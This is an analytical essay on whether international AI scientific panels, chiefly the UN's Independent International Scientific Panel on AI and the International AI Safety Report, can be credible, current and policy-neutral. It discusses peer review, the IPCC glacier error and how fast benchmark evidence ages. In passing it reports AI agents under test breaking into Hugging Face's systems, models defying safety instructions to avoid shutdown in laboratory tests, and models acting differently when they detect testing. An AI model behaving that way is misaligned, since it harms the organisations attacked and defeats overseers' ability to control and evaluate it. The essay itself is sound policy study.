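# Whether a scientific panel can give credible, policy-neutral assessments of fast-moving AI

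## The panels and what is asked of them

Governments deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI) need to know what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, but most lack the staff to find out for themselves. Since 2023 they have turned to two international groups of experts. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the UK government commissioned after hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Both groups may describe the evidence and what would probably follow from different courses of action, but they do not tell governments which course to take. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 calls this "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

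### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a judgment by a group of experts on what existing research shows. The experts collect studies, weigh each one, compare conflicting results, and report what the evidence as a whole supports, how strongly it does so, and what remains unknown. They do not run experiments for the assessment. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel, describes the task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

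The UN panel has to use judgment when it synthesizes studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, using Danish data, found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel took the difference between these results as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. Neither team measured that, so it is the panel's own inference. A reader may dispute it, since the American figure covers a single age group and two studies can differ because of their methods as well as their countries.

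Assessment is easy to confuse with several related activities. The finding that AI agents can carry out longer and longer pieces of work illustrates the differences. An AI agent is a computer system that plans and acts towards a goal with whatever tools it has, often with little human oversight.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did the primary research and produced a new measurement. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of software tasks and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each model, they worked out how long a task could be, in human working time, for the agent to finish it about half of the time. In the chart that the UN panel adapted from this work, that length doubles every 6.6 months up to October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

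A government AI institute also tests AI systems, but usually one product at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. Given METR's trend, its testers would want to know how long a new model can work unsupervised and whether it follows its instructions while doing so. How much they learn depends partly on the developers. The UN panel noted that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

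The UN panel's work on this trend is an example of assessment. The panel took METR's work as published, reported that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, and inferred that, if the rate holds, agents will soon finish jobs that now take human programmers days or weeks. It also drew on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, where agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. It added that these results were already out of date and probably understate what current agents can do. Whoever writes the assessment also has to decide whether to print the range, pick a figure or explain the gap, because doubling every seven months makes the tasks a little over three times as long in a year, while doubling every four months makes them eight times as long.

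Policy advice starts when someone says what ought to happen. In October 2026 around 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) cut off from outside networks at first. These proposals don't follow from a doubling time alone, because they also depend on how much risk is tolerable and what it is worth giving up to reduce it. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the Union's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. She and the signatories could fully accept the same assessment and still disagree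 about what to do.

Regulation binds people whether or not they found the advice persuasive. European rules will require companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market to report serious incidents. This reporting matters more as agents run unsupervised for longer.

The same person can do more than one of these things. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, also signed the October letter. Readers have to keep track of which role he is writing in to tell his assessment from his advice.

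### The Safety Report

The Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task) can do, what risks it brings and how those risks can be managed. Bengio and his co-writers published an interim edition in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. In the autumn of 2025 they added two key updates, short reports that revise part of the text between editions, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. The interim and full editions each came out shortly before an international AI summit (in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi), so their timing has depended as much on the diplomatic calendar as on the science.

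More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers under Bengio. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on the work. Outside reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also comment. The chair and the writers put their names to the text and decide what goes into it, and the advisers' governments do not have to approve it.

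The changes between the two full editions give some idea of the job. At a February 2026 session on the report, which Digital Watch summarised in *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio highlighted the rise of agents that work for long periods, hold login credentials, use the internet and interact with one another. He also acknowledged deep uncertainty about where AI capabilities and risks stand.

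### The UN panel

In September 2024, the UN's expert advisory body on AI called for a group of scientists modelled on the UN's climate panel, The Star reported in *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, governments committed the same month to creating one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later told the new panel's members that their work was scientific, whereas the advisory body's had been policy-oriented, according to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

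The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page resolution sets most of the panel's rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or an employer. They must give the UN one summary report a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a wider scope than the Safety Report's. They may also write thematic briefs, which are short reports on one urgent matter. The panel may not cover military uses of AI. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may consult outside experts informally.

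Under the Assembly's rules, the Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The list must balance regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and continue to do so if appointed.

The resolution also created the panel's main audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and other interested parties discuss how to cooperate on AI. The panel presents its annual report there, and the co-chairs also update the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year. Funding is limited. The UN Secretariat must support the panel from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, which must be made public. The arrangement is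 not permanent either. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, well before the first members' three-year terms end.

In remarks published by the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, Guterres said two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats. The General Assembly appointed the 40 people on his list in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The members come from 37 countries, and China, Germany and the United States each have two, the maximum allowed. Most are computer scientists, but some are philosophers or social scientists. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

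The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met online on 3 March and gathered in person in Madrid in April, according to its website. After three months' work and more than 60 online meetings, it released its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel (2026) announced the report as "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI. That is true only on a generous reading of "global", because two full editions of the Safety Report already existed. The panel relied on the newer edition, citing it for central points such as the dependence of safety assurance on developers' goodwill. Because of this, and because Bengio heads both bodies, the same conclusion in both reports should not count as two independent confirmations.

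The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Judging by news coverage up to mid-October, it has published nothing since. Its next annual report, which it calls its first comprehensive one, is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

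### The climate model, and why AI fits it badly

The model most often cited for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Its scientists assess published research rather than conducting their own, in cycles of roughly five to seven years, and governments approve the summaries line by line. Its reports have become the shared factual basis for climate negotiations, and advocates of an AI panel hope to reproduce this.

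AI is hard to assess that way, partly because it changes so quickly. According to the UN panel's preliminary report, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. A cycle of five to seven years would be too slow to be useful. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

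AI also differs from climate science in who owns the evidence. Climate scientists work largely from public weather stations, satellites and ice cores. In AI, private firms produced 91% of notable new models in 2025, and they keep much of what they know about those models private. Some of the more promising methods for checking a model, such as reading its internal activity for signs of dishonesty, require access that outsiders have only if the company grants it.

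AI also has no agreed overall measure. Nearly everyone accepts global mean temperature as the headline number for climate, though it does not capture everything. The closest equivalents in AI are METR's task lengths, which cover software and research work, and an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 tests into one score. Neither measures AI's effects on jobs, elections or children. The underlying tests become less useful over time, because models memorise answers that have leaked into their training data or score so close to full marks that a test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem with no counterpart in climate science.

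### Seven demands in one question

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the position of such bodies as a fragile balance. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and an institution that loses the balance loses its authority. His two-sided picture is right as far as it goes, but AI panels face more pressures than that, because speed and the companies pull on them as well. The question whether a panel can give credible, policy-neutral assessments of fast-moving AI breaks down into at least seven demands, and a panel can meet some of them while failing others:

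1. It should be credible, so that readers who cannot check the science have good grounds for relying on it.
2. It should be current, so that its findings still hold when governments read them.
3. Agreement among its members should reflect the evidence, and not just a wording that everybody could live with.
4. It should report disagreement and uncertainty fairly, without burying a well-supported minority view or inflating a weak one.
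5. It should be policy-neutral, setting out the evidence and the consequences of different options without choosing among them.
6. It should be independent of the governments that appoint, fund and read it.
7. It should be independent of the AI companies, even though they hold much of the evidence and employ many of the people who understand it.

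## What makes an assessment credible

Suppose a finance minister reads that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. She can't repeat METR's measurements, so she has to decide whether to rely on the people who passed the figure on to her. An assessment is credible to such a reader if she has good reason to rely on it without being able to check the science herself.

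Credibility in this sense differs from accuracy. An anonymous memo may turn out to be entirely right even though nobody had good grounds for relying on it when it arrived. Governments had good grounds for relying on the climate panel's 2007 report, even though its date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers was badly wrong. Credibility also differs from popularity, which is just how many people believe an assessment, whatever their grounds.

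### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues wanted to know why decision-makers act on some scientific information and ignore other work that is just as sound. In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), which drew on cases such as El Niño forecasting and groundwater management, they proposed three criteria:

- Credibility: the technical evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
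- Salience: the information bears on decisions that its users actually face.
- Legitimacy: the people affected see the process as unbiased and fair to their differing values and interests.

An assessment can be credible, salient or legitimate without being the other two. A technically excellent report on the wrong question is credible but not salient. If a report's authors all come from two countries, other governments may regard it as illegitimate however good the science is. Cash and his colleagues also found that efforts to improve one of the three qualities usually weakened the others.

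For AI panels, the sharpest conflict is between credibility and salience. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made its first report salient by having it ready days before governments met in Geneva. To meet that date, the members wrote it "in about a month and a half", co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the long cycles of the climate and biodiversity panels leave room for extensive review of drafts, while the UN panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York.

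Rules that make a panel more legitimate can also make it less credible, though not always. The limit of two members per nationality excludes a third American, however well qualified, even though American institutions produce most of the notable models. But it also makes room for people who know how models fail in languages with little training data, and the panel's science would be worse without them.

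Older bodies have settled these conflicts in different ways. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them for the United Nations University. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years, but only 31 states take part and it can be slow to respond to new issues. Line-by-line approval by 195 governments gives the climate panel political support, but slows the work and brings negotiation into the text.

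### How an outsider can judge experts

The minister still needs a way to recognise adequate evidence. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a layperson facing two experts who disagree and whose technical reasoning she cannot follow. Goldman thought she could still learn something from the experts' arguments, credentials and track records, from signs of interest or bias, and from the agreement of other experts.

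Arguments help even a reader who can't judge the premises, because she can see whether an expert answers an objection or ignores it. Goldman warned that a quick, smooth answer may only show skill in debate, but it is still some evidence, and a panel can provide it only by arguing in public. The brief on the Hugging Face incident is a small example. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. A lay reader can compare their article with the panel's announcement and see that the panel did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but described the agents' own goals as the graver concern. The dispute is therefore about how much weight each concern deserves, and the reader would next need the panel's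 reason for weighing them as it did.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they did not reach it independently. If an expert endorses 80% of the true claims put to her and 20% of the false ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four (0.8 divided by 0.2). The endorsement of a second, equally reliable expert who worked alone multiplies the odds by four again, for a total factor of sixteen. But a follower who would have endorsed whatever the first expert did adds no evidence, and Goldman concluded that a thousand such followers add none either. The forty members of the UN panel are somewhere between these extremes, because they come from different fields and countries but discussed the same sources and negotiated a single text.

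Credentials are the easiest evidence of credibility to obtain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page describes Yoshua Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Selection from a large field of applicants is also a credential, though a weaker one than it seems. Expertise was the basic test, but the panel's *FAQ* also lists the balance of regions and sexes and "due consideration to nominations from Member States" among the criteria. A prize for work on neural networks is good evidence that the winner can judge what models can do, but very little evidence that they can judge questions of youth employment or child safety, on which the panel also reports.

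A reader also has to ask what the experts stand to gain, which for AI means above all their ties to companies.

Goldman put particular weight on track records because a layperson can sometimes check them without help. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when predicted. In 1990 the climate panel predicted that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Warming since then has been about 0.2°C per decade, which is below the central estimate and roughly at the bottom of the range. The first report from the UN's AI panel is only a few months old, so nobody can yet check its track record in this way.

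### How review makes a finding checkable

Review gives the minister evidence about a particular finding, provided she can see it happen, whereas credentials and records are only evidence about people. The doubling of AI task lengths is a convenient finding to follow through review, because the UN panel left a small discrepancy in it. The summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months, but the chart's figures are 4.6 and 6.6 months, which round to five and seven. The difference is worth asking about because task lengths grow about eightfold in a year if they double every four months, but about sixfold if they double every 4.6.

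Whether anyone drafting the chapter knows METR's work well enough to question the "four" depends on which authors are chosen. The authors then circulate a draft so that outsiders can object to specific wording. When a reviewer asks where the "four" comes from, the authors answer in writing and either correct the figure or name the second source behind it. An editor who didn't write the chapter checks that they have dealt with the comment. Once the body publishes both the comment and the answer, the minister can see that somebody raised the problem and how it was resolved. If the error still gets through, later readers can report it through a correction procedure.

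The climate panel does all of this on a large scale. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose among them. Anyone who declares relevant expertise may comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, and governments then comment on the final draft of the summary. Each chapter has review editors, and the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies. According to the panel's own fact sheets, the three main reports of the sixth assessment cycle, which ended in 2023, had 782 authors and review editors, cited more than 66,000 sources and drew 199,637 comments.

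The Safety Report uses a lighter form of review, in which the advisory panel and invited reviewers send in comments. The UK government's procedural notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), commits Bengio and his writers to an open process and allows them to note dissenting views where differences persist. The 2026 edition names its reviewers but doesn't print their objections, so readers know that a Google DeepMind employee and a civil-society researcher saw the draft, but can't tell whether comments from either led to changes.

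The UN panel's preliminary report seems to have had no outside review. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists a three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings, all among members. It describes the report as laying the foundation for "wider consultation with external experts." Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the report, and nine UN officials served as rapporteurs, but they were support staff. The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Members may have shown passages to colleagues, since the founding resolution allows informal consultation, but if they did, there is no public record of it.

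| | Climate panel, sixth cycle | Safety Report 2026 | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 782 authors and review editors | More than 100 contributing experts | 40 members |
| Outside review | Open to experts, then to governments as well | Invited reviewers and nominees of about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | None described |
| Comments and replies | Published | Reviewers named, comments not printed | None |

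The main obstacle to answering review comments was the UN panel's short schedule, since the replies themselves would have taken little time. The climate panel's volume on physical science drew 78,007 comments on roughly 2,400 pages, or about 33 a page. At that rate, the 39 pages of the UN panel's main text would have drawn some 1,300. If each reply took five minutes, forty members could have answered them all in under three hours each. Even at half an hour per reply, each member would have needed only about two working days. But the climate panel normally gives reviewers up to eight weeks with a draft, which is longer than the UN panel spent writing.

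A year before the launch of the panel's July report, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups release their reports as public drafts as soon as they had approved them, and issue final versions after consulting a wider expert committee. Policymakers would get the findings early and know that they were provisional. The panel's members call the July report preliminary, so it could still serve as such a draft, but they would have to collect comments on it and answer them publicly. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked for this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* a week after the launch, along with a published method for weighing evidence. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

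### The glacier error

Heavy review does not guarantee credibility either. In the Asia chapter of its fourth assessment, published in 2007, the climate panel wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, or sooner, was "very high". The date was not based on any peer-reviewed study. The panel cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which took the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, whose author got it from an interview with an Indian glaciologist.

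The passage contradicted itself, because the glaciers were supposed to be gone by 2035 but also to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then. The same section gave their present area as about three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres. According to *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010), by Graham Cogley and three fellow scientists, the area figures apparently came from a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, and the year in that study was 2350.

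One reviewer had pointed out that the text contradicted itself by saying the glaciers would both vanish and shrink, and the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was. The authors kept the date, and the review editors allowed it. When a paper from India's environment ministry disputed the climate panel's account of the glaciers in late 2009, the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel conceded that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

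The UN and the climate panel then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's committee published its report, *Climate Change Assessments*, in August 2010. It judged the process successful overall, but wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with serious comments. It also wanted authors to concentrate on the most important comments, which a chapter team can easily miss among thousands. The committee asked for firmer handling of sources that had not been peer reviewed. Banning them was not feasible, because journal articles made up only 59% of the references on impacts and 36% of those on cutting emissions in the panel's 2001 assessment, compared with 84% of those on physical science.

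By the end of 2011 the climate panel had adopted a written protocol for handling possible errors and a conflict-of-interest policy, and had set up an executive committee that could respond between sessions. It also gave review editors clearer duties. No error as well known has turned up in the two cycles since, but there was only one in the four cycles before the reform, so this is weak evidence that the reform worked.

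AI panels are more exposed to this kind of failure than the climate panel was. Many of the UN panel's references are preprints (papers released before peer review), company documents or web pages. If the panel waited for journals, it would have nothing recent to assess, so somebody has to do the checking that a journal would have done.

The error's effect on public trust is hard to establish. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell between 2008 and the turn of 2010, chiefly among people with strongly individualist or conservative views. But they were studying the effect of emails hacked from a British university, and their survey closed before the climate panel admitted the glacier mistake. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used the volume of web searches to study both events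 in *Public Interest in Climate Change over the Past Decade* (2014). Searches for sceptical terms jumped each time, but the effect disappeared within a few months. Search volume doesn't measure trust, and neither study can show whether the reforms won back anyone's trust. I think the evidence rules out little more than a lasting collapse of public interest in the science.

### A panel without a track record

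The UN panel has published one report and one brief, and nobody has had time to find out how often it is right. A sceptical minister might therefore say that its procedures are irrelevant, and ask why anyone should believe it over another group of forty capable people.

Her objection is strong against the panel's own judgments, such as its reading of the American and Danish job figures. It is much weaker against figures the panel only passes on, because METR and the other measurers have records of their own. Readers also don't have to take the panel's word for those figures, since the report has 386 numbered references they can check.

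The reply is sound but limited, because the reference list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has several faults. In its findings on education, the panel reports gains from AI tools where teachers were well prepared, but its only source is a 2017 paper on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave laptops to schoolchildren. Julian Cristia and colleagues studied primary schools in rural Peru, not AI tools, and found no effect on maths or language scores. Two different papers on African health care carry the same web link, so at least one link is wrong. The Safety Report is listed under two numbers. The links for the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath lead to pages that their owners keep updating, so a reader next year may no longer find the figures that the panel saw.

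These faults are small, and none of them affects the report's central warnings. A layperson can find them, which is evidence of the panel's openness but also suggests that no outsider spent that hour checking the report before publication.

Checking line by line has two limits that more careful referencing wouldn't remove. A list of sources shows only what the authors used, and the minister doesn't know the field well enough to tell whether they passed over a better study pointing the other way. Checking can also take too long. From the spring of 2007, anyone could have traced the 2035 date back to *New Scientist*, but the correction came almost three years later. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said that the panel's numbers ran through May, and that in AI this already felt like a while ago.

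The speed of the field does help the panel test its predictions sooner. The climate panel had to wait decades to learn whether its 1990 prediction was right. The UN panel could check its projection about programming tasks that take days or weeks within a year or two, if its members said what they meant by "soon". They could start a track record in the annual report due in May 2027 by marking which of their July 2026 claims had proved correct.

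## Keeping an annual report current

A minister who wants the UN panel's overall view of AI has to rely on its July 2026 report until the next annual report comes out in May 2027. Some findings last much longer than others, so a report's publication date is a poor guide to whether it is still current. A 2016 finding that a handful of firms make the world's most advanced chips would still be right today, but a record test score can be out of date a week after publication.

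### Three delays

Evidence ages at three stages on its way to the minister:

- The research delay runs from an event to the first published evidence about it.
- The drafting delay runs from the evidence cut-off, the date after which new findings no longer enter a report, to publication.
- The shelf time runs from publication until the next report replaces it.

Research delays can be long because careful measurement is slow. RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering that the UN panel cited in July 2026, dates from November 2024. For comparison with the AI agents, METR had 61 human experts work on the tasks for up to eight hours at a time, and few organisations can afford to repeat that for every new model. The panel can't shorten this delay, though it could have printed the date next to the result.

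Panels have more control over the drafting delay. The climate panel's 2021 volume on physical science covered papers that journals had accepted by the end of January, and came out in August. Writing on the first full Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and the report was published on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming, abstract reasoning and science, and Bengio had to add a note about it at the front. The UN panel was at least as quick. Its chart of test scores stops in April or May 2026 (two headings on the chart give different months), one or two months before the release.

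Shelf time varies most. Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the climate panel and three years for the biodiversity panel. The Safety Report has come out about once a year. The UN panel has to report annually, and the first gap between its reports will be ten months. Stanford University's AI100 project reports every five years, so its 2021 edition, which appeared fourteen months before ChatGPT, remained the newest until 10 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the new edition uses employment figures for June 2026. If the project keeps to its cycle, people will still be citing those figures in 2031.

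### The evidence dilemma

These delays matter because of the evidence dilemma, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted from the Safety Report. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may spend money on a danger that turns out to be small or block a useful product, while one that waits may face a harm it can't undo. A scientific panel has no authority to say which mistake is worse, but it can shorten the wait for evidence, which is the main practical reason to keep its work current.

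The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and described work that would bring evidence sooner. Testers could have models carry out tasks in realistic settings instead of answering quiz questions. Researchers could look inside models for hidden dangerous behaviour, and companies and governments could monitor systems after release. But other people have to do this work, and the panel noted that few have invested enough in the more realistic tests.

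The dilemma is also easy to abuse. If evidence always comes too late, a lack of evidence is never a reason to hold back, and people can defend almost any measure against almost any danger. At the July launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is true, but the same is true of most new technologies, and a missing guarantee is not evidence of danger. Bengio also pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, which is the kind of support the argument needs.

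Tucker and colleagues came close to this objection in their criticism of the panel's September brief. The panel had written that experts disagree about whether AI could lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this is. The three critics thought this presented a contested story as neutral and then used it to justify concern. In their view, corporate liability already gives governments enough reason to act, without any claim about catastrophe. They have a point that governments don't need to settle the question of extinction before holding a company responsible for a break-in. But liability mostly applies after the damage is done, so it doesn't help with a harm that nobody could repair or pay for.

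Medicine has a well-documented case of fast action on thin evidence. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug then under trial against COVID-19, to higher death rates. The World Health Organization (WHO) suspended that part of its own trial three days later. The study's data came from a private company, Surgisphere, which would not let independent auditors see the full records. The WHO resumed the trial on 3 June, and three of the four authors retracted the paper the next day. The mistake delayed the trial by nine days. The harm would have been far greater if the WHO had abandoned the trial, so the case supports acting on weak evidence only when the step does little harm and is easy to reverse.

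Demands for more evidence can also be misused. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared calls for more proof before regulating AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay rules for decades. They favoured rules that would themselves produce evidence, such as duties to document and report on AI systems.

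So the dilemma fairly describes the situation, but it is a bad argument for any particular measure. A panel could make the dilemma harder to abuse by stating, for each danger, what evidence it expects, roughly when, and whether governments could still reverse the harm by then. The July report doesn't go that far. It says that mistakes with AI are "not always reversible" without saying which ones are.

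### How fast a figure ages

For a measure that grows steadily, a reader can work out how much the delays cost. If it doubles every *T* months and her evidence is *L* months old, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

Take the doubling time of four to seven months for AI task lengths. The UN panel's test scores run to about the end of April 2026, and if its evidence on task length were equally fresh, the figures would age like this:

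| When the minister reads it | Age of the evidence | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, 1 July 2026 | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| September brief | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| End of December 2026 | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Next report, May 2027 | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A report stays within a factor of two only if its evidence is never older than one doubling time, *T*. A panel with a two-month drafting delay would therefore have to publish every two months if *T* is four months, or every five months if *T* is seven, so an annual report would be too infrequent in either case.

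The panel's evidence on task length was older than its test scores. The panel adapted its chart from a page by Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, whose data end in December 2025, and the scale on the chart is marked only up to four hours. In May 2026, seven weeks before the panel's release, METR added a model to its own chart that managed tasks of at least sixteen hours, or two working days. The panel's projection about tasks that take programmers days or weeks had therefore partly come true before its release, at least for software tasks and by METR's standard of success in half of the attempts.

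A minister can largely do without a new report if the panel publishes a growth rate with a date, because she can update the old level herself until the trend changes. This trend did change. Someone still using the earlier doubling time of 6.6 months would have expected growth of about 3.5 times in a year, while the newer doubling time of 4.6 months gives about 6.1 times. AI can also improve beyond what a test can measure. METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above sixteen hours. Eight times that would be more than three working weeks, so by May 2027 the panel may have no trustworthy figure to replace the old one.

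On Epoch AI's index of about 40 tests, the panel's figure for the rate of improvement has also gone out of date less than the scores it reported. The panel's chart shows the best score rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. By then the best score had reached 167, above the highest mark on the panel's chart, which is 150.

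The formula doesn't work for percentages, because a score can't pass 100. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the panel reported about 95%, which leaves at most five points to gain. On FrontierMath it reported 88%, but only for the three easier of the test's four tiers. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ. Epoch had also issued a corrected version of the test in June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, and the panel doesn't say which version its 88% refers to. Still, the 88% would have misled a minister who used it in September to judge how much mathematics AI still couldn't do.

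### Which findings last

The business figures in the July report went out of date almost as fast as the scores. The panel gave annualised revenues of $47 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI. In August, Reuters, citing an unnamed source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and *The Business Times* reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI.

Evidence on jobs changed more slowly, and the studies still disagreed, as they had when the panel reported. The panel had put the relative fall in employment among young American workers at roughly 15%, and by June 2026 it was 19%, according to Infobae's report on the AI100 study. The Danish data still showed no effect on earnings or hours. A 2026 study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment.

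The panel's findings on how concentrated AI computing and chipmaking are should stay accurate for years. It estimated that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. It also named steps in the chip supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. Data centres and chip factories take years to build, so these shares can't change much between annual reports.

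Findings about missing methods also stay current for longer. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Someone could invent a method next month, but other researchers would then have to show that it works, and companies would have to adopt it. The panel's list of evidence gaps should hold up too. For example, the panel says researchers can't yet tell whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains across whole economies, and economists will have to wait years to find out.

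The July report mentions accumulating cases of agents violating instructions, but its examples of models breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down come from laboratory settings. Two weeks after the report's release, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The disclosure greatly strengthened the evidence for the panel's statement that reliable methods of control were lacking.

The panel opened its chapter on evidence with the test scores, which go out of date faster than the rest of its material. It would serve readers better by giving a dated growth rate and a link to current values, and using the prominent pages of an annual report for concentration, missing methods and gaps, which change less in a year.

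### Faster ways to publish

The United Nations presented the panel as a body "designed to move with the technology", and the July report promises updates throughout the year. Other bodies have tried several ways of keeping up, or proposed them:

| | Speed | Review | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key updates | Months after a full edition | Shorter text, smaller writing team | The first wait was the longest |
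| Thematic briefs | About ten weeks in the only case | None announced outside the panel | They tend to follow the news |
| Living systematic reviews | Searches as often as monthly | Peer review of new versions | Costly to keep up |
| Emergency advice | Days | Mostly among the advisers | Late data, little openness |
| Standing working groups | Six months | A committee of experts | Nobody has tried them for AI |
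| Live data pages | Days | The owner's own checks | Old values can change |

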